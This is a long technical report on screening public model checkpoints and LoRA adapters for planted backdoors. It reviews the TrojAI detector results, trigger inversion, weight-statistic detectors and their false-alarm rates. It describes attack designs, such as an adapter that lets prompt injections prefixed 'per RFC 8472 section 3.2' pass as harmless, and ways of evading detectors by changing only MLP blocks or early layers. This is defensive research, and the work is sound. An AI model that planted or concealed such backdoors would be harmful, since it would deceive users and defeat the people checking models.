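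Tampering is hard to confirm because ordinary training can produce similar behaviour by accident. Researchers use the term "natural backdoor" for a pattern that reliably changes a model's answer although nobody planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for such patterns in 54 public image and language models. A working trigger therefore shows that a model is vulnerable, but showing that someone tampered with it requires other evidence, such as training records or a comparison with the base model. The toxic-comment classifier may just be bad at handling odd text.

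Earlier searches had the same difficulty. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) tested 200 public models that guess a person's age or gender from a photograph. Three detection methods all flagged the same three models as suspicious, but the tests could not establish whether the models' faults were natural or planted. *SecurityNet* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse, a detector that reconstructs possible triggers, flagged 20.9% of one set of public image classifiers and 13.7% of another. The researchers had assumed that all the models were clean, and they judged the flags to be false after inspecting the reconstructed triggers.

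No one seems to have publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in the weights of a checkpoint in circulation. This is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, since few people have looked. *CLIBE*, *CatchBackdoor* and the study of normally trained models together cover 303 models. Even if all 303 were clean and the tests would have caught any backdoor, the base rate could still be as high as 1%, ten times the rate in the running example. Most of those models were also small classifiers, unlike the large language models that people now download. Victims are unlikely to report a backdoor either, because a model that misbehaves only on a rare input gives them little reason to suspect one.

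Backdoors in model weights may be rare for now, because malicious code in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads it, while a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Malicious code's advantage is shrinking as people give AI agents access to their files and passwords. Zeng and colleagues point out that a backdoored agent needs only one short command to download and run an attacker's program.

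Undeclared fine-tunes may be much more common than backdoors. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety training. The tags declare the change, so these models are not cases of tampering, but they show how many people make this kind of change. Nobody knows how many others do it without declaring it. A screener needs separate base-rate estimates for undeclared fine-tunes and backdoors, and a plan that still works if either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.

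## The TrojAI programme: detectors tested on hidden sets of models

Researchers have no collection of confirmed attacks, so they have to test detectors on models they backdoored themselves. The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and published a final report by Reese and colleagues in January 2026. Teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and several partners built the models and ran the tests.

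The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and can't inspect its training data. Anyone who downloads a checkpoint is in the same position.

### Hidden models and public scores

The testers built 19,264 models for the rounds, about half of them with backdoors:

| Kind of model | Number | Typical backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers and question-answering models | 6,882 | A word or phrase changes the answer |
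| Image classifiers | 6,790 | A coloured shape or photo filter changes how the model labels a traffic sign |
| Malware and network-traffic classifiers | 2,568 | A pattern of altered features changes the verdict on a file or connection |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 1,912 | A pattern in the surroundings changes what the agent does |
| Object detectors | 918 | A patch makes the model overlook or misplace an object |
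| Large language models | 194 | A phrase makes the model add an advertisement to its answer |

Large language models made up only 1% of the total, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters.

Each round had a public training set and a hidden test set, and most had a second hidden set called the holdout. Teams developed their detectors on the public models and sent them to NIST as programs, which ran on an isolated machine without internet access. This kept people from studying the hidden models by hand. Teams could submit about every 12 hours. According to IARPA, the results went on a public leaderboard, and after each round the testers analysed the submissions to learn under what conditions the detectors worked.

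A detector had to give the probability that a model contained a backdoor. At first the testers ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which punishes confident mistakes. If p is the detector's probability and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty for one model is:

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The score is the average cross-entropy penalty, so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half that. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored, the penalty is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9, although both wrongly classify the model as backdoored. Teams therefore spent much of their effort adjusting how close to 0 or 1 their detectors' probabilities were. One team got the best cross-entropy of its round, 0.147, by restricting its detector to two possible outputs. Another submission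 from the same team separated clean from backdoored models better but scored 0.244.

The programme later switched to AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it fair for a competition but hard to use in screening, where the false-alarm rate at one particular threshold matters most. A rough conversion is possible by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width. The detection rates are then:

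| AUROC | At 5% false alarms | At 1% false alarms | At 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would find 22 of the 100 tampered checkpoints in the running example and raise about 100 false alarms. Real detectors can do better or worse, because an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any detection rate from 0 to 95% at that false-alarm rate.

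A badly placed threshold can also make a detector useless. In an August 2024 round on Windows malware classifiers, the testers analysed the five best detectors, whose average AUROC was 0.72. The accuracies they report imply that, at a threshold of 0.5, these detectors together flagged 83% of the backdoored models and 72% of the clean ones.

NIST warns that leaderboard scores show only how a detector did on one particular dataset and do not measure its general quality.

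### Weight analysis with a linear classifier

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in the numbers of the weights, without running text or images through the model. One of the simplest versions in TrojAI was also one of the best. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents it, and Reese and colleagues set out the procedure. It needs a training set of models with the same architecture, each known to be clean or backdoored:

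1. If the models all come from one base model, subtract the base model's weights so that only the changes remain.
2. Rescale each tensor so that those with large values don't dominate.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models.
4. Within those tensors, use each weight on its own as a score and calculate its AUROC, A. Keep the 1,000 weights with the largest |A − 0.5|.
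5. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 weights.

The regression gives the probability of a backdoor as:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

Here, t is the list of 1,000 selected weights from the checkpoint, and the coefficients w and the constant b come from training on the known models. The classifier then needs only about 1,000 multiplications to score a new checkpoint, and most of the work is in making the training set.

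This procedure compares weights in the same position in different models. That makes sense for fine-tunes of one base model, since fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values. It fails for models trained from different random starting points, because two networks can do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order. Sorting the values in each tensor before comparing them addresses this. On image classifiers from a separate 2022 competition, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a small digit recogniser and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign model.

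Sorting also discards information about position, which makes detection worse where the positions already match. In a TrojAI round with fine-tuned image models, it lowered the AUROC for one architecture from 1.00 to 0.80. A screener of public fine-tunes should therefore start with the unsorted version. An attacker could defeat that version by reordering the units, but the file would then differ from its base model almost everywhere, which is a reason to inspect it more closely.

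The detector from a team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) uses summary statistics instead of individual weights. It calculates measures such as the minimum, maximum, mean and norms for each tensor and gives them to a classifier built from decision trees. Reese and colleagues give results for seven rounds. The detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 in five of them, and in six it took between 9 and 50 minutes to evaluate all the models.

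Both methods need examples of backdoored models, but a third, from the University of California San Diego, can work without them. It applies to classifiers with a backdoor that sends any input to one chosen class. That class tends to have unusually large positive weights in the network's final layer because such varied inputs must all lead to it. The detector sums each class's final-layer weights and applies a standard outlier test to the totals. Examples of clean and backdoored models still help to set the threshold, because the totals also vary in clean models.

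### Trigger inversion for images and text

Trigger inversion means searching for an input that makes a model show backdoor behaviour. For an image classifier, the search starts with a set of clean pictures and one class that the attacker might have chosen as the target. A patch pattern p and a mask m, which determines where the patch covers the picture, turn each clean picture x into:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

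The program runs the altered pictures through the model and calculates how small changes to m and p would affect the answers. It then adjusts both to make the target class more likely, with a penalty for a large mask, and repeats this many times. It does the same for every class and compares the patch sizes. A planted trigger usually gives one class a much smaller patch than the others. Neural Cleanse, the detector that flagged many public image classifiers in the *SecurityNet* study, works this way.

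Searching every class to the end takes a long time. K-Arm, a detector from a team led by Purdue University, switches between classes and concentrates on those whose patches are small or shrinking fast. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Its choices are partly random, so it can return to classes it has neglected. In one TrojAI model, the patch for the real target was larger than many of the others until the fifth round of the search, so a program that dropped unpromising classes early would have missed it.

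Object-detection models are even harder to scan, because the search must also cover which object the trigger affects and where it sits. Some older scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in a round that allowed 10 minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN narrowed the search first and finished in a few hundred seconds.

Text needs a different approach because a word can't change gradually into another word. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. These can change gradually, and the search raises the probabilities of words that push the model towards the wrong answer. PICCOLO then takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to their presence, rather than trying to recover the whole trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its AUROC was around 0.9.

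A related method, DBS, deals with searches that end in a meaningless blend of words. It gives each token i in the vocabulary a number zᵢ and turns these numbers into shares:

shareᵢ = e^(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/τ)

DBS starts with a high temperature τ, which gives many tokens similar shares and lets the search move easily between them. It then lowers τ in stages, because at a low τ one token has nearly the whole share, but the search easily gets stuck on a wrong one.

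Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it can produce evidence that a reviewer can check, whereas a weight classifier gives only a probability. If inversion finds a trigger, the reviewer can add it to new inputs and see whether the model misbehaves.

### Where each method worked

In the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best trigger-inversion detectors had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. In the language rounds of 2021 and January 2022, the range was 0.92 to 0.95. For some later rounds, Reese and colleagues give results for both methods:

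| Round | Hidden test models | Best AUROC, trigger inversion | Best AUROC, weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 420 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

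Weight analysis can be fragile. Between the first and second object-detection rounds, the linear classifier's AUROC fell from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.56, depending on its configuration. The first round used two architectures and one dataset. The second used three architectures and several datasets, with only 121 public training models, or about 40 per architecture. A public hub is more varied than either round, so a screener would probably have to train a separate classifier for each popular base model and use other tests for fine-tunes of less popular ones.

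Weight analysis was also less accurate on larger models in the ICSI team's tests, which kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. The likely reason is that a large network has many weights it hardly needs, so training can spread a backdoor thinly among them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* likewise warns that signs of poisoning may be fundamentally hard to find in models with much more capacity than their task requires. However, the ICSI comparison did not isolate the effect of size. Larger models also give the classifier more features to choose from, so it needs more training examples, and some architectures may hide backdoors better than others.

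The problem may be less serious for fine-tunes of a known base model. Reese and colleagues say that having one source model made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for odd patterns in how a model differed from it. TrojAI couldn't settle whether this advantage outweighs the effect of size in large language models, because its two detection rounds for them offered only 12 and 11 public training models, far too few to train a classifier on weights.

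Those two rounds gave opposite results. In April 2024, two teams scored a perfect AUROC of 1.00, one of them with a detector that searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. But the round used only 12 hidden models. If six of them were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still have an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The backdoors were also easy to find because the models had memorised their triggers. After the word "mercury", for example, one model always continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase.

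The testers then designed backdoors in which the trigger changes the content of the answer without producing a fixed text. The model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product, often in wording that was not in its training data. In the October 2024 round, which used 136 hidden instruction-following models, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6 and worse cross-entropy than constant guessing. Reese and colleagues concluded that large language models made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", but a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published the same year found most of the backdoored language models in their test.

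### Overfitting and sensitivity to settings

A detector can do well by memorising the models it learned from. To check for this, the testers ran the detectors from the February 2021 image round on that round's public training set and its two hidden sets, the test set and the holdout set. Three early submissions by one team did very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the public models and better on the hidden ones, so it had probably learned something more general. Repeated submissions might also have let teams tune their detectors to the test set, but results were not noticeably better on that set than on the holdout set.

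The testers then took detectors from three image rounds, held from August 2020 to February 2021, and ran them on models from the other rounds. All three rounds used the same general task, but several detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others. One team's December 2020 submissions failed on both the earlier and the later models. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of backdoor. A screener's measured error rates can therefore go out of date when people start fine-tuning a new base model or training in a new way.

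A detector's accuracy also depends on its training settings. The testers took one of ICSI's detectors, which had an AUROC of 0.987 and was third in its round when they selected it. They varied one setting at a time, trying 128 values within the range its makers suggested, and for each value they retrained the detector and ran it on 119 models. When they varied the learning rate, which controls how much the detector changes at each training step, it wrongly flagged clean models 9.4% of the time and missed backdoored ones 11.1% of the time. When they varied the depth of its decision trees, the rates were 7.9% and 2.9%. The mistakes did not come from one clearly bad range of learning rates that a user could avoid.

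A screening programme should therefore fix a detector's settings before measuring its error rates, and measure them again after any change. Varying the settings can also provide information about individual checkpoints. For one detector of backdoors in PDF-malware classifiers, the models it classified least accurately tended to be those whose scores changed most when the testers changed a setting. A first tier that needs little compute could run at several settings and send checkpoints with unstable or high scores to the next tier.

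### Natural trojans

Some false alarms in TrojAI came from working triggers that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans, another name for the natural backdoors in the previous section. They arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. A patch that imitates the shortcut can change the model's answer, and trigger inversion will find that patch just as it would a planted trigger.

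According to the Purdue team, natural triggers were prevalent in the August 2020 image round because its models had not had adversarial training. These triggers caused many false alarms. The testers tried to make the models they built for the programme resistant to such patches, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Most public checkpoints have probably had no such treatment. The lower of Neural Cleanse's two false-alarm rates in the *SecurityNet* study was 14%. At that rate, trigger inversion alone would wrongly flag about 14,000 checkpoints in the running example.

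The Purdue team built Ex-Ray to sort natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose that a scanner has found a patch that makes the model label pictures of class V as class T. Ex-Ray works in three steps:

1. It finds the smallest group of internal units that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping the activity of these units between pictures of V and T must make the model confuse the classes in both directions.
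2. It does the same for pictures of V with and without the patch.
3. It compares the two groups. If they overlap substantially, the patch uses ordinary differences between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%. Ex-Ray needs clean images of both classes, which a screener may not have for an unfamiliar checkpoint.

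Ordinary mistakes can also look like backdoors. A March 2024 round included 24 clean network-traffic classifiers. Three detectors from one team gave 72 verdicts on them, and 11 were false alarms. Eight of those 11 were for the six classifiers that most often mistook harmless traffic for an attack. A reference set therefore needs to include some inaccurate models.

Flagging a natural trojan is a false alarm if the screening is meant to find tampering, because nobody made an undeclared change. But a company deciding whether to use the model at a border crossing or in a car may not care where the weakness came from, since an attacker who discovers the trigger can exploit it either way. A screening programme could therefore record "has a working trigger" and "shows signs of tampering" as separate findings, and use only the second to calculate its predictive value.

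If the base model is available, a reviewer can also try the trigger on it. If the trigger works equally well there, whoever made the fine-tune probably didn't plant it. A trigger that works only on the fine-tune remains suspicious, although honest training can also create new shortcuts.

### Backdoors that fire only some of the time

Natural triggers make it harder to detect a backdoor that doesn't always work. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. Many inversion detectors use the success rate of the trigger they reconstruct as evidence of a backdoor, but the reconstruction is rarely perfect. ODSCAN reports that patches in clean object detectors could succeed more than half the time, while its reconstructions of planted triggers often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. A success rate of 60% could therefore come from a clean model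 or a backdoored one. ODSCAN also checks the model's confidence in each object, which helps to separate the two cases.

An attacker could make the overlap worse by planting a backdoor that fires on only half of the inputs containing the trigger. Such a backdoor might still be useful to the attacker. Reese and colleagues describe a benchmark for language models in which even backdoors with low success rates made attempts to bypass safety training much more successful.

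Weaker backdoors are not always harder to find, though. In a September 2024 round with agents trained by trial and error, detectors were right 85% of the time when the recorded attack success rate was 100% and 89% of the time otherwise. The margins of error overlap, and not all of these detectors depended on reconstructing a trigger. At most, the result suggests that a backdoor trained to work every time may leave clearer traces in some models but not be easier to detect in all of them.

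### What pooled detectors gained

In 10 of the first 11 rounds, numbered 0 to 10, combining the teams' detectors gave a cross-entropy between 14% and 47% lower than that of the best single detector. In round 2 it was 3% higher. For each round, testers from Johns Hopkins University took the best submission from every team that did at least slightly better than guessing. They trained a set of decision trees to combine the teams' scores into one, and tested the combined detector on models left out of the training.

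In the December 2020 round, for example, pooling lowered the cross-entropy from 0.300 to 0.204, which means the typical probability given to the right answer rose from about 74% to 82%. Some of this useful gain may come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than better separation of clean and backdoored models. The decision trees also learned from labelled models in the hidden test set. Someone screening public checkpoints has no such labels and would have to train the combination on models made in a laboratory.

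Reese and colleagues cite Condorcet's jury theorem to explain why pooling should work. Under the theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently of the others. The detectors' errors were not independent. In the September 2024 round, 17 detectors from five teams judged 48 agents and were right 87% of the time, but 12 of the 17 missed the same backdoored agent. If their errors had been independent, the chance of 12 or more missing a particular agent would have been less than one in ten million. Four of the 48 agents, each with its own trigger pattern, accounted for 34 of the 106 errors.

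Two teams supplied 14 of the 17 detectors, so some of this overlap comes from near-copies of one method. But the 12 misses came from at least two teams, because no team had more than seven detectors. Some backdoors were harder to find than others, and more detectors of the same kind would not have helped much.

Shared misses matter most when tests run in parallel, because each test is there to catch what the others miss. Shared false alarms matter more when tests run in series. Two trigger-inversion detectors would be a poor pair in series, since a natural trigger can set off both. Weight analysis and trigger inversion should be less likely to share false alarms, because a natural shortcut may not leave the same marks in the weights as a planted backdoor. A screener would still have to measure how much their errors overlap.

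The difference in computing time is another reason to combine the two methods, and one of the TrojAI teams recommends using weight analysis to select checkpoints and trigger inversion to verify the result. Suppose the first tier has an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores follow the two bell curves described above. To catch 90 of the 100 tampered checkpoints in the pool of 100,000, it would need a threshold low enough to flag about 14,900 files. At five minutes per file, trigger inversion on the flagged files would take one machine 52 days, compared with 347 days for the whole pool. ODSCAN needed roughly five minutes for an object detector, but large language models can take much longer.

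## Weight-only detectors for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are the easiest public checkpoints to screen by weight analysis, because each file contains only the change to the base model. Their small size also makes them easy to collect in bulk. *LoRA backdoor threat* (Hepburn, 2026) describes how a 35 MB adapter could turn a trusted model into a tool for stealing data. A hundred thousand adapters of that size would take up 3.5 terabytes, compared with 1,400 terabytes for the same number of full models with 7 billion weights each, stored at two bytes per weight.

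The calculations are also quick. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, computed one useful statistic for an adapter with 196 matrix pairs in under a second on one processor core. At that speed, one core could process 100,000 adapters in less than 28 hours.

### Measuring an adapter's update

An adapter adds s·BA to a weight matrix of the base model. Detectors mostly measure the product BA rather than B and A separately, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the model unchanged.

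Any such product can be split into simple pieces:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds something along one direction u in its output. The singular value σ is the strength of that piece, and the pieces run from strongest to weakest. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 of them per matrix. Three statistics summarise the singular values:

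- The **Frobenius norm**, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), measures the overall size of the update. It also equals the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of BA.
- The **concentration**, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), is the share of the strongest piece.
- The **spectral entropy**, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, is low when a few pieces dominate.

Two tiny adapters can have the same B, with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), but different A. In the first, A has rows (2, 2) and (1, −1), so BA has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). In the second, A has rows (2.2, 2.2) and (0.4, −0.4), so BA has rows (2.6, 1.8) and (1.8, 2.6).

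| | First adapter | Second adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4 and 2 | 4.4 and 0.8 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Concentration | 67% | 85% |
| Spectral entropy | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The two updates are equally large, but the second is more concentrated in one direction.

In a real model, BA may have 4,096 rows and columns, so computing its singular value decomposition directly is slow. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) instead writes B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length one. Multiplying by such a Q doesn't change the nonzero singular values, so BA has the same ones as R₁R₂ᵀ. For a rank-16 adapter, R₁R₂ᵀ has only 16 rows and columns.

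### Concentrated updates as a sign of a backdoor

In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoor to make the weight update more concentrated, because it only has to connect a trigger with a response. The first version of the paper, from February, used 500 rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. The 400 clean adapters were trained on eight public datasets of instructions, questions, mathematics and code. The other 100 were poisoned, half with a rare token as the trigger and half with a particular phrase or pattern. The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples.

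The detector adds up the updates to the four attention matrices in layer 21, where the backdoor signal was strongest. It then calculates five statistics: the three above, the largest singular value, and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of the matrix are far larger than the rest. It turns them into a score in four steps:

1. It compares each statistic x with the clean adapters: z = (x − clean mean) / clean standard deviation.
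2. It squeezes each z into the range from 0 to 1, using ½(1 + tanh(z/2)).
3. It multiplies each result by a weight learned from labelled adapters and adds them up. Kurtosis has a weight of 0.45, concentration 0.35, and the other three together 0.20.
4. It flags the adapter if the total is above 0.718.

For example, one poisoned adapter had a kurtosis of 5.4, while the clean adapters averaged 2.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2. Its z-score was therefore 2.75, which was rescaled to 0.94, and its total score was 0.88.

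The researchers used a validation set to place the threshold a quarter of the way up from the highest clean score to the poisoned scores. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector caught 48 poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged one clean adapter. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the reference set, so they were similar to the reference set.

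A revised version of the paper keeps the four attention matrices separate, which gives 20 statistics instead of five, and adds the Qwen and Gemma model families. The detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters in each family. Each family needs its own calibration, because an adapter's base model affects these statistics more than a backdoor does. How well clean and poisoned adapters separate also depends on the layer. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines four measures of separation, layer 21 of the Llama model scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored only 0.07. An attacker who changed only early layers might therefore evade the detector.

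### Backdoor or training recipe?

A detector can separate poisoned from clean adapters perfectly without detecting the backdoor. If researchers train the poisoned adapters for longer than the clean ones, or on a different dataset, the weights will differ even without a trigger, and the detector may learn that difference instead. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues kept the rank the same, but they don't report the number of training steps, learning rate, amount of data or underlying dataset for the poisoned adapters, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

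One of their checks does point to the backdoor itself. They took the strongest output direction, u₁, of one attention matrix's update and compared it with every token in the vocabulary to see which tokens it would make more likely. They looked in the top 20 for fragments of "HACKED", the attacker's intended response, and recorded a rank of 21 if there were none, as happened with every clean adapter. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.6 at 3%, and 20.4 at 1%. Longer training alone would not put "HACKED" near the top of the list.

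At 1%, though, this trace had almost disappeared. If the detector still caught such adapters, it must have used some other difference, perhaps a subtler trace of the backdoor or something about the recipe.

Lelle's experiment controlled the training recipe better. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorised instructions to an AI system. The poisoned adapters labelled injections as harmless if they began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. Every adapter had rank 16 and was trained for 200 steps at the same learning rate. The clean training set had 546 examples, and the poisoned sets had between 15 and 24 more. Because the number of steps was fixed, training made 5.9 passes through the clean set and about 5.6 or 5.7 through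 the poisoned sets, a difference that is unlikely to matter much.

Lelle tested 19 statistics on four clean and 30 poisoned adapters. The best one measures how much the Frobenius norms of an adapter's 196 updates vary, after adjusting each norm for matrix size. The clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, which gives an AUROC of 1.00. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would put all four clean adapters at the top or bottom of the ranking about once in 23,000 tries, so this result was probably not luck, even with 19 attempts.

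The backdoor seems to have left a real but faint trace. The gap between the two groups is only about a third of the spread of the clean scores, though Lelle presents it as large compared with that spread. The average norm of the updates that changed most was about 3% higher in the poisoned adapters. An ordinary change in the learning rate or the length of training could easily have a bigger effect.

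The results at other ranks support this concern. The statistic again separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, but the rank-16 threshold caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic leaves out the scaling constant s, which usually depends on the rank, and this may explain part of the shift. A screener can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a different threshold for each rank. The learning rate and the number of steps are harder to allow for because an uploader need not disclose them.

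The two papers also report different signs of a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that concentration was one of the two most important statistics, but measures of concentration performed close to chance on Lelle's adapters, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle's backdoors showed up mainly as larger updates.

On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC of Lelle's best statistic fell to 0.65, and no other statistic of the same kind exceeded 0.70. Differences between random seeds outweighed the effect of the poison. Some of the 19 poisoned adapters had only three or five poisoned examples and hardly worked as backdoors, so missing those would do little harm. But 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96% on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B one, so an attacker can plant a reliable backdoor in a larger model with a smaller change to the training data.

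### What the clean samples allow

Even if the recipe played no part, these tests used too few clean adapters to establish a low false-alarm rate. The one-sided 95% upper bounds are:

| Test | Clean adapters | False alarms | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, February version | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, revised version, each model family | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
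| Lelle, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 0 | 53% |

Lelle set the threshold at the highest of the four clean scores, so the test could not have produced any false alarms. A fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four. At that rate, a pool of 100,000 adapters would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

A false-alarm rate of 5.8% would mean about 5,800 false alarms per 100,000 clean adapters. The revised detector's true rate may be far lower, but only on adapters like those in its test. The researchers trained all the clean adapters in that test themselves, and a statistic that flags abnormally large updates would probably also flag many of the unusual but harmless adapters among public uploads.

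### Attacks that the detector has not met

A screener doesn't know in advance which attack to look for. PEFTGuard, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, is a neural network trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters. Its input is every entry in the adapter's updates to the query and value attention matrices of each layer. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, these entries take up about 4 GiB of memory for a single large adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, or 3.3 TiB for 850 training examples.

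Pitzalis and colleagues designed the detector Z-PEFT to need much less space. It divides each update among the layer's attention heads, which are units that work in parallel, and calculates 16 statistics for each head. A logistic regression then combines them. The same 850 examples take up only 164 MiB. The "Z" stands for "zero-shot", which here means that the detector can be tested on kinds of attack that were missing from its training. It still needs training on labelled adapters.

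To compare the detectors, Pitzalis and colleagues used PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters that the makers of PEFTGuard had built. In one test, the adapters sorted news stories by topic, and there were four kinds of attack, with triggers such as an inserted sentence or a certain writing style. Each detector trained on three kinds and then had to find the fourth:

| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen attack | Preparation and training time |
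|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.94 | 31 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 0.84 | 24 hours (the limit) |
| February method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 0.47 | 1.5 minutes |

The February method was right 97% of the time on its makers' adapters but did no better than guessing on PADBench's. Unfamiliar attacks only partly explain this, because even when the method was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 for three of the four kinds. The comparison is a little unfair, since PADBench includes only two of the four attention matrices that the method was designed for, and the revised version might do better.

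Z-PEFT was more robust but still did poorly on some adapters unlike those it was trained on. Its AUROC on unfamiliar ranks was between 0.96 and 1.00, so it was not just recognising the rank. On a different attack missing from its training, its AUROC was 0.64. When Pitzalis and colleagues left out all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, the AUROC on those adapters was 0.26. This is well below chance, so it usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. A screener should therefore check how an adapter was made before trusting its score, and send unfamiliar types to another test.

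Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies, but they chose each threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, a number nobody has for a public pool. If the scores follow the two bell curves from the previous section, an AUROC of 0.94 means detecting about 46% of backdoored adapters at a 1% false-alarm rate. In the running example, that would produce 46 true alarms and 999 false ones.

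All three detectors also ignore the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process a token after attention has gathered information from other tokens. These blocks mattered most in Lelle's experiment. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on prompts with the trigger and replaced the outputs of some of its matrices with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of one MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the output of the value matrix left it at 47% or higher, whichever layers Lelle chose. An attacker could train an adapter that changes only the MLP blocks, leaving these detectors nothing to measure.

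### From a suspicious score to a trigger

A high score on any of these detectors gives a reviewer little to investigate, so the next tier has to run the model. Running it can also reveal backdoors that weight measures miss. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters when given a summary of their weight changes, but flagged 41 when given a summary of their outputs.

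Lelle tested a simple method of this kind, which adds 21 possible trigger phrases, one at a time, to prompts that the adapter should label as injections. It flags the adapter if one phrase gets far more of these prompts labeled harmless than the average phrase does. The method separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, even after Lelle removed the real trigger from the list.

The method worked because the list still had five other phrases containing "RFC". A strongly poisoned adapter had learned to respond to almost any RFC reference. New RFC references in the same format triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, compared with only 17% for references to other standards in that format. With no RFC phrases on the list, the method caught 25 of the 30 adapters. The five it missed all had between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable.

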